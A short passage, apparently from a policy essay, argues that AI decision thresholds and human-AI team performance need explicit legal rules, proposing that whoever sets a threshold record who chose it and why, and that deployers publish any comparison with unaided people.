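Values and team performance seem to need explicit rules, while standards could probably cover logging. A rule on values could require whoever sets the threshold to record who chose it, whom they consulted and why they chose it, without demanding a number. Some organisations would treat this as a formality and write "0.10, chosen by the product team". A patients' group could still learn from that entry that no patient was asked, which it can't learn from a log.

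A rule on team performance would be more expensive to follow. The Swedish screening trial needed more than 100,000 women, and few providers could run a trial that large for each product. The law could instead require deployers to publish any comparison they have with unaided people, with its margin of error, or to state that they have none.
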